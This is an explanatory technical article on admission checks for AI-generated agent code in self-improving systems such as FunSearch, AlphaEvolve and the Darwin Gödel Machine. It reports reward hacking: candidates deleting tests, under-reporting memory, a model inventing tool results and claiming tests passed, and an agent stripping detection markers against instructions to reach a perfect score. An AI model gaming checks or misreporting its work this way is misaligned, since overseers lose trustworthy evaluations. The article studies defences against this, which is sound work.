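# Admission checks for automatically generated agent code before it is evaluated

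## What an admission check is and what it saves

An admission check, also called a gate, validation or prescreening, is a test that a machine-written program must pass before it receives a score, or before its score counts. These checks are used in systems, most of them built since 2023, in which a language model writes a program, other code measures how well it works, and the model uses the result to write a better one. The check rejects programs that cannot run, that do not work with the measuring code, or that would interfere with the measurement. It does not assess how well a program works.

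### The loop

All these systems share a loop. A language model or coding agent, called the proposer, writes a candidate, which is a new program or a change to an existing one. The candidate goes through the admission check. The evaluator, which consists of trusted code, tests and data, then runs the candidate and scores it. The scores determine which candidates the system keeps and builds on.

In many cases the proposer is rewriting an AI agent's code. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, call the software around an agent's language model a harness. The harness manages what the model remembers, controls its turns, runs its commands and verifies its work before it stops. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, prefer the word scaffold. The harness-rewriting systems described here change only the code around the model.

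An agent that repairs bugs might have a harness with a function named `solve`, which takes a bug report and returns a patch. The proposer reads the logs of failed repairs, finds that long test output pushes earlier instructions out of the model's input, and rewrites the harness to send long output to a file. The rewritten harness is the candidate. To score it, the evaluator calls `solve` on perhaps fifty bugs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits a program's files, network, time and memory, and counts the patches that pass a set of hidden tests. Fifty repairs can take hours and a good deal of money, while checking the new code for an error such as a missing bracket takes about a second.

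*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this sort for command-line agents. The system first checks that a candidate harness can run and record traces of its own execution. If it finds a problem, it sends the candidate back for repair, up to a fixed number of attempts. When a candidate passes, the system tries it on a few related tasks, then runs it repeatedly on a development set of 100 tasks. The candidate replaces the current harness only if the set of runs is complete and its pass rate beats a baseline fixed beforehand.

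Admission and adoption are separate decisions. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adoption means that the candidate becomes the next agent if the system accepts it, and otherwise the old agent stays. Admission comes earlier. In *EnactOpt* (2026), which evolves harnesses for embodied agents, passing the compatibility checks makes a candidate eligible for evaluation, but doesn't show that it performs better or even that it still behaves as its predecessor did. The literature does not always separate the two decisions. Shah and Kathrotia's "acceptance gate" covers both, since it requires the changed code to execute and to lose no performance on held-out tasks.

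### Six kinds of check

| Check | Fault it catches | In the bug-repair example |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Code that the compiler or interpreter cannot read or build | A bracket is missing |
| Interface conformance | Missing functions, wrong arguments, or output the evaluator cannot read | `solve` has become `solve_bug` |
| Time and memory limits | Programs that hang or exhaust the machine | A retry loop never ends |
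| File and credential access | Programs that reach files, keys or networks outside their task | The harness opens the file with the account's access key |
| Protection of tests and permissions | Changes to the tests, the scoring code or the program's own limits | The harness deletes a test that its patch fails |
| Reproducible builds | Results that depend on leftover files or one machine's settings | The harness works only because an old compiled module is still on the disk |

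Compilation and interface faults are common and mostly accidental. *Scaling Closed-Loop Feature Channel Configuration with LLMs* (2026), a study in which language models write image-classification networks, sorts 1,348 candidates with code errors by error message. The largest group, 426 candidates, had generic runtime errors, but 370 had mismatched function signatures and 192 lacked a required function, so interface faults made up about 42 percent of the total.

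The sandbox usually sets limits on time, memory and files, and these become admission checks when code that breaks them is refused. *ATLAS* (2026), a system that searches for optimisation algorithms, enforces a time limit on every problem instance. Its documentation also calls for treating generated code as untrusted and running it in a disposable container without sensitive files, network access or inherited credentials.

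The tests need protection because a search keeps whichever candidate scores highest, and a candidate that weakens a test may score very high. Shah and Kathrotia list weakened test assertions and deleted execution logs among the failures recorded in earlier work. Their remedy is to keep grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox. They trust written prohibitions less, which have no effect unless code blocks the forbidden action.

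Build checks establish exactly what a verdict applies to. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the speed of the code they write, compiles every program with one fixed set of tools and records the settings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) goes further and ties each verdict to the version of the program, the version of the verifier and the identity of the environment. If a candidate fails and the proposer repairs it, the repaired version counts as a new candidate, so the earlier verdict does not apply to it.

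### Reading the code and running it

A static check reads or compiles the code without running it. ATLAS marks a program invalid if it lacks the function that the evaluator will call. Static checks can also enforce policy. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026), a proposer may rewrite only the text that a robot-arm agent reads, and a static gate inspects every rewrite. The gate allows at most 12 bullet points of general rules, which may not contain numbers. Any number in a fact about the robot must appear in a tool result that the fact cites. The proposer is told why a rewrite failed and gets up to three tries. A rewrite that passes is then tested on 24 validation tasks, which the new and old harnesses each attempt three times, for a total of 144 simulated episodes.

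A static check cannot establish that the program works. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of model-written programs for industrial controllers, counts a candidate as "eligible" if it keeps the required interface and a translator can turn it into C. Some further faults can appear only when the system builds and runs the C code. Dynamic checks run the program to find such faults. The usual one is a smoke test, a short run that takes little compute and shows whether a program works at all, as in the harness-search systems Meta-Harness and Harmony Harness. A dynamic check executes unvetted code, which is a reason to put the static checks first and to keep the sandbox closed during the smoke test too.

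Programming contests have used the same sequence for decades. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) describes the standard procedure of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. The judge first compiles the submission and returns "compile error" if that fails. Otherwise, the judge runs the program on each test case under fixed limits and can return "time limit exceeded", "memory limit exceeded", "runtime error" for a crash, or "wrong answer" for output that differs from the reference. The contestant sees the first failure.

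A wrong answer can be grounds for refusing admission or part of the score, depending on what the score measures. If the evaluator counts correct answers, a wrong answer is a result and belongs in the score. PerfArena measures speed, and a fast program that gives wrong answers would distort the comparison, so it times only programs that pass a correctness test. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two program-search systems from Google DeepMind, add another filter between admission and the full score. They use staged evaluation, which scores a candidate on a few tasks that need little compute before deciding whether to test it on more.

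### Why a refusal is not a zero

A compile error and a wrong answer both score zero for a contestant, but the difference matters in a search because the proposer learns from the record. Suppose the rewritten bug-repair harness is missing an import and the system records zero repairs out of fifty. Anyone reading that record, including the proposer, would conclude that sending long output to a file ruins the agent, even though that idea was never tested.

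*The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies a general problem with automated research agents, which judge ideas by the scores of programs even though those scores vary from one implementation of an idea to the next. A crash is the extreme case. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, describes an agent that ran out of memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale". The program had built one large matrix that it did not need. Once this was fixed, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

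Most of a benchmark's zero scores can come from invalid submissions. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on loosely specified business requests, 548 of 2,646 runs scored zero. Of those, 509 were invalid submissions and 39 were valid work that earned no credit for quality.

Programs that score zero also tie with one another, so a search can't use their scores to choose between them. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) describes a contest problem on which nine runs of a search method called FlashEvolve ended at zero. In each run, the first program stored as the best passed no public tests. Later programs that also passed none only tied with it, so it stayed the best, and every attempt to improve the best program started from it. Finer verdicts would have helped these runs only partly, because many failing programs on this problem ran normally but gave wrong answers.

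Systems differ in how they treat code that fails these checks. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) gives the worst possible fitness to any candidate that fails to import, breaks the interface or runs out of time. It also returns the first error message and the offending line to the proposer, which identifies the failure as a bug, though the candidate still ranks last. PerfArena stores the verdict on failing code without making up a running time for it, and counts the program as a miss in a separate measure of how often a model produces working code. *M* (2026), which evolves memory programs for agents, allows the proposer a limited number of repairs and discards the candidate if it still fails.

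Some failures are caused by neither the idea nor the code. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain run by language models, 22 of one model's 288 calls failed in the first round. The simulation treated each failure as an order for zero goods and logged a rule violation, as if the model had chosen it. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) avoids this by leaving interrupted runs unscored and continuing or replacing them. It still counts timeouts and memory failures against the agent when the agent caused them. A usable record therefore needs to allow a score, a refusal with its reason, or "no result, run it again".

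### What a check saves

A small model shows when a check pays for itself. Let *b* be the share of candidates that are broken, *g* the cost of the check and *E* the cost of a full evaluation. Let *α* be the false-rejection rate, the share of sound candidates that the check refuses, and *β* the false-admission rate, the share of broken candidates that it passes. Every candidate incurs *g*. Only sound candidates that pass and broken candidates that slip through incur *E*. The expected cost per candidate is

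*g* + [(1 − *b*)(1 − *α*) + *bβ*]*E*

As an invented example, let *b* = 0.3, *α* = 0.02, *β* = 0.1, *g* = $0.05 and *E* = $10. Sound candidates that pass the check make up 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.686 of the total, and broken ones that pass make up 0.03. The expected cost is $0.05 + 0.716 × $10, or about $7.21, compared with $10 without a check.

That figure makes a strict check look better than it is, because a check that refused everything would cost only five cents per candidate. The cost per sound candidate scored is a fairer measure. It is about $10.51 ($7.21 / 0.686) with the check and about $14.29 ($10 / 0.7) without it. The check lowers this cost as long as *g* is less than *b*(1 − *α* − *β*)*E*, which is $2.64 here.

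Measured values of *b* depend on what counts as broken. *irace-evo* (2025), which uses a language model to rewrite optimisation code in C++, reports that 4 of 30 program variants failed to compile in one run and 6 of 30 in another. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* re-ran 3,779 programs written for its troublesome contest problem. Of these, 4.8 percent failed to compile, 21.0 percent had runtime errors and 3.8 percent ran out of time. Counting all three as broken puts *b* close to the invented 0.3. Including the 52.5 percent that gave wrong answers would raise it above 0.8.

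The time and computation a check needs vary just as much. Harmony Harness's checks call no language model and take from seconds to a few minutes. By contrast, *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026), which measures token use by self-improving agents, reports a round in which a smoke test used 69,715 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and the validation after it used 534,126. At that ratio, and with the invented error rates, a check saves more tokens than it uses only if more than about 15 percent of candidates are broken. Even the smoke test was wasted in this round, because the existing harness had already scored 100 percent and a candidate had to score strictly higher to replace it.

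In the model, every broken candidate uses up a full evaluation unless the check catches it. That is reasonable for a program that hangs, or for a harness that catches its own errors and fails all fifty bugs at full cost. But many broken programs crash immediately, and the check saves less on those than on programs that fail late. If a broken candidate costs only $0.50 before it stops, the cost per sound candidate scored is about $10.21 without the check and $10.09 with it, so the saving shrinks from $3.78 to $0.12. If a broken candidate costs only $0.10, the $0.05 check loses money.

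The two kinds of error also do damage that the formula leaves out. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), on automated research into data systems, points out that passing a hopeless candidate wastes one evaluation, while rejecting a good one discards an improvement before anyone has measured it. The formula barely reflects the second loss. If *α* rises to 0.5, the check rejects half of all sound candidates, possibly including the best program of the search, but the cost per sound candidate scored rises only to $11.00.

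In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), the grader rejected 94 files for formatting errors, such as a renamed or misplaced key, but the scores of the recovered files did not differ detectably from those of valid files. Time limits can also exclude good work. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which examines the agent test Terminal-Bench, 11.8 percent of the timed-out runs that received a grade had passed.

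False admissions are worse than the formula suggests when the broken candidate scores well. *Vulcan* (2025) reports an early experiment in which a language model wrote rules for managing a cache, a small fast store of recently used data. The programs consistently under-reported the memory they used for each object, so they exceeded their memory budget. Programs with memory-safety bugs also passed. After fifty rounds, the evaluator showed gains of 3 to 5.1 percent over a standard rule, but part of those gains came from the under-reporting.

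## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: time limits, memory limits and valid output

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2023) describes Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model rewrites one function inside an otherwise fixed program. The evaluator runs each new version under time and memory limits and discards it if it exceeds a limit or returns invalid output. The system stores the remaining programs in a database and uses some of them as examples in later prompts. A FunSearch candidate controls much less of the program than the cache rules in Vulcan did, so it has fewer ways to distort its own score.

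### Cap sets and invalid output

The best-known FunSearch result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of three in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given *n*. With *n* = 2, for example, a cap set cannot contain (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) together, because they add up to (0,3).

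The user supplies a skeleton, a complete program with one function for the model to improve. For cap sets, this function, `priority`, gives each list a number. The skeleton computes all these numbers, then repeatedly adds the highest-priority list to the set. After each addition, it finds the lists that would now complete a forbidden triple and sets their priorities to minus infinity, so it can never add them. For example, if (0,0) is in the set, adding (0,1) blocks (0,2). The skeleton stops when no lists remain, and the score is the size of the set.

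A candidate cannot produce an invalid cap set, whatever priorities it assigns. A bad `priority` function produces a small set, which gets a low but valid score. "Invalid output" here means that the run gave no usable score. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives the test in pseudocode. A sandbox runs the program on one input and returns the output and a flag showing whether the program ran without syntax or runtime errors. The evaluator records a score only if the flag is true and the output is not empty. It also rejects a function that calls an earlier version shown in the prompt that produced it.

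The fixed skeleton also improved the search. Mathematicians use admissible sets to build large cap sets, and FunSearch found a full-size admissible set in two of five runs. A variant in which the model had to write the code that ordered all the lists found none in five runs. Both versions used the same trusted step to exclude forbidden combinations, so the difference came from how much code the model had to write. Five runs is a small sample, but the variant's average result was also worse.

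A program enters the database if it produces a score on at least one input, even if it fails on the others. This keeps programs that work on small inputs but run out of time on large ones. It can also rank a program higher for failing, depending on how the system combines the scores, which the pseudocode doesn't specify. Suppose the score is the negative of the number of bins used to pack some items. A program that scores −10 on an easy input and −100 on a hard one has a mean of −55. A program that scores −10 on the easy input and times out on the hard one has a mean of −10 if the system ignores the missing score. Replacing the missing score with a penalty would remove that advantage.

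### Limits and discarded programs

No general method can determine from a program's code whether it will ever stop, so FunSearch limits how long each program can run. For cap sets, the sandbox allows 30 seconds per input and 2 gigabytes of memory. The limits are 300 seconds and 5 gigabytes for bin packing, and one graph problem needed 900 seconds and 64 gigabytes. The sandbox also blocks internet access.

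Romera-Paredes and colleagues used on the order of a million samples from the language model to obtain their results, but they do not report what share of them the evaluator discarded. Their supplement gives enough detail to calculate a rough upper limit on timeouts in one experiment, the search for the full-size admissible set, which took about two million programs. Repeating it would take five servers, each running 32 evaluators at once, for two days, or about 27.6 million seconds of evaluation time. The time limit for this problem was 120 seconds, so at most about 230,000 programs, or 11.5 percent, could have reached it. The calculation does not limit how many programs crashed, because a crash takes very little time.

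FunSearch builds each prompt from two programs in its database, which excludes discarded programs, so the model gets no information about its failures. Repeated mistakes matter little when a fast, cheap model generates millions of samples, but they matter more when a search is limited to a few thousand candidates.

### AlphaEvolve: marked regions and a user's evaluator

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is a search of that kind. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), the system needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, and it can spend hours evaluating one candidate on specialised chips. It can change hundreds of lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch evolved at most 10 to 20 lines of Python.

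The user puts the comments `EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `EVOLVE-BLOCK-END` around the code that may change. The rest is the skeleton. The model usually proposes an edit by quoting an exact passage of the current code and giving its replacement. The user also supplies an `evaluate` function, which runs the candidate and returns one or more scores.

Because the candidate can now produce the final answer, `evaluate` often has to check that answer. In a search for large graphs with some property, `evaluate` runs the candidate, checks that the resulting graph has the property and returns the graph's size. In AlphaEvolve's search for faster matrix multiplication, the evaluator rounds every number in a proposed method to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that an approximately correct method can't pass as exact.

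Circle packing is a simpler example, in which the task is to place 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Google's tutorial includes an evaluator that returns minus infinity and an explanation for the model if any circles overlap or leave the square. A complete check must compare all 325 pairs of circles. It should first confirm that every coordinate and radius is a finite number. A comparison with the special value "not a number" is always false, so an overlap test could miss an overlap.

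The type of the output also needs checking, because time and memory limits do not catch values of the wrong type. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studies how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that candidates sometimes raise their score by returning an unexpected type of value that the evaluation function mishandles. InfoQ (2026) describes another fault that these limits miss, which is fast code that is wrong in ways the tests do not catch.

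### A three-stage cascade

AlphaEvolve offers optional staged evaluation, which Novikov and colleagues call a cascade. The user arranges the tests in groups of increasing difficulty, and a candidate must do well enough on each group to reach the next. The first run is small and is meant to remove faulty programs.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates and a full evaluation costs $10. With invented costs and pass rates, a three-stage cascade might look like this:

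| Stage | Candidates tested | Cost per candidate | Total cost | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small input | 1,000 | $0.02 | $20 | 60% |
| Several medium inputs | 600 | $0.50 | $300 | 25% |
| Full evaluation | 150 | $10.00 | $1,500 | Final score |

The cascade costs $1,820, while giving every candidate the full evaluation would cost $10,000. The first stage alone would leave 600 full evaluations, at a total cost of $6,020, so the second stage accounts for slightly more than half of the saving.

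The cascade will also lose some good candidates. Suppose ten of the 1,000 would score very well on the full tests, and the first stage passes 95 percent of such programs and the second passes 80 percent of those that remain. On average, 7.6 of the ten reach the full evaluation. Each costs about $239 to find, compared with $1,000 without the cascade, so the savings could fund tests of more candidates and yield more good ones. These figures exclude the cost of generating each candidate with the language model, which would reduce the advantage.

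### How AlphaEvolve records a failure

AlphaEvolve is now generally available as a Google Cloud service, but users still run the evaluator on their own machines. The service sends out candidates and receives scores. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three gates. The evaluator first checks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's main logic. Next it runs functional tests in an isolated environment, and then it measures performance. A candidate that fails the first gate skips the other two and receives a large fixed penalty, such as minus one trillion.

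Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends that the evaluator inspect the parsed code before compiling it and reject programs that use certain Python functions, including `eval`, `exec` and `getattr`. Ordinary programs also use `getattr`, so this rule will reject some sound candidates. If a program runs for more than 30 minutes, the evaluator should stop it and submit a penalty with a note about the cause. Submitting a result matters because it releases the lock that the service places on each candidate during evaluation. The reference also advises users to test the evaluator with deliberately broken programs before starting a search.

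A numeric penalty for failure can rank a failed program above a correct one. The reference suggests a penalty of −100,000 for a timeout. For users who want a faster program, it also suggests submitting the negative of the running time in milliseconds as the score. A correct program that took two minutes would then score −120,000 and rank below one that timed out. A penalty of minus one trillion avoids this, as does the minus infinity used in the circle-packing example.

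Google's advice on scoring incorrect programs seems to conflict. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells users to keep correctness as a hard gate, so that an incorrect program gets a failure score however fast it is. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, because this gives the search a signal that the program is close to correct. An evaluator can do both by scoring every incorrect program below every correct one. It can rank incorrect programs by the number of tests they pass and compare speed only among correct programs.

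The documentation is also inconsistent about error messages. *Evaluator implementation patterns* says that the failure type and logs are for later analysis and that AlphaEvolve does not use them to guide the search. The architecture guide and the API reference say that the model receives such information in later prompts. If they are right, a candidate that receives a flat penalty can still help the model avoid the same mistake, which a discarded FunSearch program could not.

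### Open implementations

AlphaEvolve's code is closed. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which introduces a similar system, calls OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve the two most prominent open-source frameworks. OpenEvolve can evaluate programs in stages, each with its own time limit. An example configuration in a fork of OpenEvolve allows 30 seconds for a quick validation and 120 seconds for the next stage.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) checks each edit before running it. It uses the same markers as AlphaEvolve and verifies that the model has left the code outside them unchanged. If an edit is invalid, the system tells the model what went wrong and asks for a new one. It then compares the new code with programs it already has. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, where 1 means that the numerical representations of two programs point in the same direction, a language model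 judges whether the change is meaningful. This second check is for novelty, so it can reject a program that works.

After running a program, ShinkaEvolve stores the program's score, other measurements and written feedback, and includes them in later prompts. The early checks are especially useful when the candidate is an AI agent. In one experiment, Lange and colleagues evolved agents that solve competition mathematics problems. Each agent could call a language model up to ten times per problem, and the evaluator ran it three times on 30 problems, so testing one candidate could take 900 model calls. Replacing an invalid edit takes only another request to the model that writes the code.

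LLM4AD's *Evaluate Module* describes a platform that runs candidates in separate processes with time limits and fixed random seeds, so that repeated runs use the same random numbers. The platform can also prevent division-by-zero failures by replacing ordinary division with a protected version. This keeps a promising program from crashing over one bad value, but the score then applies to the modified program, and the original might still crash elsewhere.

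### Where the limits reject good programs

A time limit rejects slow programs whether or not they are correct. In eight dimensions, the FunSearch skeleton calls `priority` once for each of the 6,561 possible lists. A function that took 5 milliseconds per call would need about 33 seconds and exceed the 30-second limit, even if it led to a record cap set. Losing it could matter, since only 4 of 140 runs found the record set of 512 lists. Raising the limit to 300 seconds would admit that function, but every program stuck in an endless loop would occupy an evaluator ten times as long.

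The right time limit depends on the task. *Evolving LLM fine-tuning hyperparameters with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* describes a search in which each evaluation trains a language model. The search uses a limit of 40 minutes, longer than the 30 minutes in the API reference, so that a full training run can finish. With a shorter limit, the controller would cancel jobs that were still running normally.

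Measured time also varies with the machine's load. A program that takes 28 seconds on an idle server passes a 30-second limit, but a 10 percent slowdown brings it to 30.8 seconds and the evaluator rejects it. FunSearch ran 32 evaluators on each server, so programs may have slowed one another down. Google Cloud recommends a few warm-up runs and then taking the best of several measurements. This works for scores based on run time because interference from other programs usually adds time, but it doesn't help a candidate that the evaluator stopped on its first run. Rerunning stopped candidates on a quiet machine would help, but programs that are stuck would then run to the time limit twice.

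Early stages of a cascade can make a more systematic mistake if they test only small inputs, because they can reject programs that are faster on large ones. Suppose program A needs *n*² microseconds for an input of size *n*, while program B spends half a second preparing its data and then needs 10*n* microseconds. With *n* = 100, A takes 0.01 seconds and B takes about 0.5 seconds, so a first stage that compares speed would reject B. With *n* = 10,000, A takes 100 seconds and B takes 0.6 seconds.

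In the worked cascade, testing more candidates made up for the good ones that the early stages lost. That would not help here, because the first stage would reject every program that works like B. It could also remove what Lange and colleagues call "stepping stones", weaker solutions that later programs build on to reach better ones. A first stage that checks only whether the program runs and gives a valid answer would keep B in the search, but would send more weak programs to the next stage. A user who wants to filter on speed could include one large input in the first stage, or occasionally give a rejected program the full evaluation to check whether the filter is removing good programs.

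## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: a rewritten agent must still be able to edit code

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a faulty program wastes only one evaluation, because the language model that writes the next program is not part of the candidate. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code, so a candidate may later write new candidates. An agent that can no longer edit files cannot write a successor, so the system keeps a new agent only if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase.

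The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on coding tasks instead.

### One round of self-modification

The system starts with an archive that holds one agent, a small Python program that calls a fixed language model. The agent has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other shows files and overwrites them whole. Each round has five steps:

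1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue, the usual form for a bug report or feature request.
3. The parent applies the proposal to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The evaluator runs the child on coding tasks and scores it.
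5. If the child compiles and can still edit a codebase, the system adds it to the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

The prompt for o1 includes interface rules. Every tool needs one function that describes it and another that runs it, and the code should not contain `while True` loops, which can leave an agent stuck. If a child breaks these rules anyway, only the tests and time limits can catch the fault. The rules also differ between runs. One ancestor of the best agent on the first benchmark used the fields `minItems` and `maxItems` to describe a tool's input, but the prompt for the second benchmark forbids both.

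The admission check also affects the choice of parents. For an agent that solves a share *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children, the selection weight is

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

The agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 20 percent has a weight of about 0.05. With four working children, the first agent's weight would fall to 0.1. Broken children do not count towards *n*, so an agent whose ten children were all broken has the same weight as an equally good agent that the system has never tried. That is reasonable if the failures were bad luck, but it wastes rounds if the parent's edits usually break something.

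### The editing test

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real issues from Python projects, and the agent must change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot contains programming exercises in six languages. On both, a child first attempts ten fixed tasks, which check that it can still edit a codebase. The ten SWE-bench tasks all come from Django, a web framework. Staged evaluation then determines how many more tasks the child attempts:

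| Benchmark | Tasks attempted so far | Condition for further tests | Further tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 10 | The agent can edit a codebase | 50 |
| SWE-bench | 60 | It solves over 40 percent and ranks in the archive's top two | 140 |
| Polyglot | 10 | It solves over 40 percent | 50 |

The paper gives no pass mark for the first ten SWE-bench tasks. If an agent had to solve at least one, the system would discard about 11 percent of agents that were as good as the initial agent. The initial agent solved 20 percent of SWE-bench tasks, and with that chance on each task, it would fail all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰. Requiring only that the agent change some code would avoid this error, but it would admit agents whose edits are useless.

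The Polyglot threshold is high for a sample of only ten tasks. The best agent in the main Polyglot run solved 38 percent of the 50 tasks. If it had a 38 percent chance on each of the first ten, it would solve at least the required five only about 32 percent of the time. The actual ten may be easier than this assumes, but a good agent could still miss the larger test through bad luck.

In the pseudocode, evaluation comes before the validity check. The check controls which agents enter the archive, while the staged evaluation avoids running broken agents on the full set of tasks. On SWE-bench, 51.3 percent of the new agents, or 41 of 80, could edit code. About 49 percent were therefore broken, well above the 30 percent in the earlier cost example.

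Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, or about $5.83 each. At that price, testing each of the 39 broken agents on 50 more tasks would have added about $11,400 to a run that cost about $22,000. Skipping those tasks probably saved less than that, since a broken agent may stop early.

### Agents that work but perform worse

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) raised the share of SWE-bench tasks its agents solved from 20.0 to 50.0 percent over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the full Polyglot benchmark, where o3-mini powered the agents during evaluation, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

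A child could enter the archive even if it performed worse than its parent, and this helped the search. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored lower than their parents before a later one beat all its predecessors. A variant of the search that always chose the best agent as the parent reached only 39.7 percent.

Another variant had no archive and kept only the latest agent that could still edit code. It reached just 23.0 percent on SWE-bench, and only 32.5 percent of its new agents could edit code. The editing test rejected agents that had lost this ability, but a poor change that left the agent working stayed in place and made later improvements harder. The search needs the archive to recover from such changes.

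Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, rely on the score alone. Their published algorithm has no separate admission check, and the best agent so far writes the next version. A broken agent should drop out because it scores badly, but that depends on the scoring formula. For an agent that solves a share *p* of its tasks, the formula is

*U* = 0.5*p* + 0.25(1 − cost/$10) + 0.25(1 − time/300 seconds)

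Costs above $10 count as $10, and the system stops an agent after 300 seconds and halves its score for that task. Under this formula, an agent that crashed immediately, solved nothing and cost nothing would score 0.5. The initial agent solved 17 percent of its SWE-bench tasks, and it averaged $1.91 and 130 seconds per task across all benchmarks. With those figures it would score about 0.43, less than the crashed agent. The experiment also included easier tasks, which would raise the initial agent's score to about 0.59. A separate admission check would reject the crashed agent regardless of the mix of tasks.

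The best SWE-bench agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherited an admission check that one of its ancestors had written. If a patch is empty or changes only test files, the check makes the agent try again, for up to three attempts in total. It identifies test files by the start or end of their paths, such as `tests/` at the start. A file at `package/tests/test_x.py` matches none of its patterns, so the check would accept a patch that changed only that file.

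### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce false reports of tool use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when given very long input, sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of running the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it ran a tool. If the model imitated the log instead of using a tool, it would copy the markers into its text, where a detection function could find them. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding false reports. If it made none, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every model call. Its score was the average over the three tasks.

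The search ran for 150 rounds. One agent scored 1.67 without gaming the measure. Its ancestors had tried several remedies, including code that deleted invented tool reports from the output. Another agent reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two changes to the original code. It replaced the marked log entries with entries in a different format, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The detection function found no markers, so it reported no false tool use even though the agent had not solved the problem.

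The researchers were able to find the cause because the archive records every code change. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by a company involved in the research, says that preventing such behaviour needs more work.

The editing test doesn't catch this, because an agent can remove the markers and still edit files. The detection function failed because it relied on a signal that the candidate's own code produced. Missing markers could mean that the model had made no false reports or that the code had stopped writing markers, and the function scored both as success. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the function from the agents during self-modification. Gaming was more frequent when the function was visible, but hiding it did not prevent this case.

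A safer evaluator would run the tools itself and keep a log that the candidate could not write to. It could then count any report from the model without a matching log entry as false. SWE-bench scoring is closer to this design because the evaluator runs the hidden tests on the changed code instead of relying on the agent's report that they passed.

### Hyperagents: an editable proposer

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite themselves, but they cannot change the step in which o1 proposes an improvement. The designers wrote that step for coding tasks, so it works poorly on other tasks. A successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026), combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work that the evaluator scores. The meta agent edits the program, including its own code, and at the start its only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase.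 It can also access earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds remaining.

On Polyglot, the median score across five runs rose from 14.0 to 34.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, similar to the earlier system's result. Hyperagents also improved at tasks other than coding. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The best agents reached a median accuracy of 71 percent on test papers, compared with 63 percent for an existing hand-written reviewer.

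The edits to the meta agent contributed to the improvement. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from earlier runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, these meta agents raised the task agent's accuracy by a median of 62 percentage points. The original meta agent's median gain was zero.

This design makes the admission check harder. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, solving a coding task takes much the same skill as writing a successor, but predicting whether a conference will accept a paper does not. A child could have a good task agent and a broken meta agent, and the accuracy of its predictions would not reveal the fault. The Hyperagents pseudocode includes a validity check, but a comment describes the admitted children only as "compiled", which is a weaker condition than being able to edit code.

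The rule for choosing parents could waste many selections on an agent with such a fault, because it again divides an agent's weight by one plus its number of compiled children. If two agents have equal scores, and one has four compiled children while every child of the other fails to compile, the system would select the second agent five times as often. Asking each child to make a small edit to a copy of its own code before it enters the archive would catch many of these cases.

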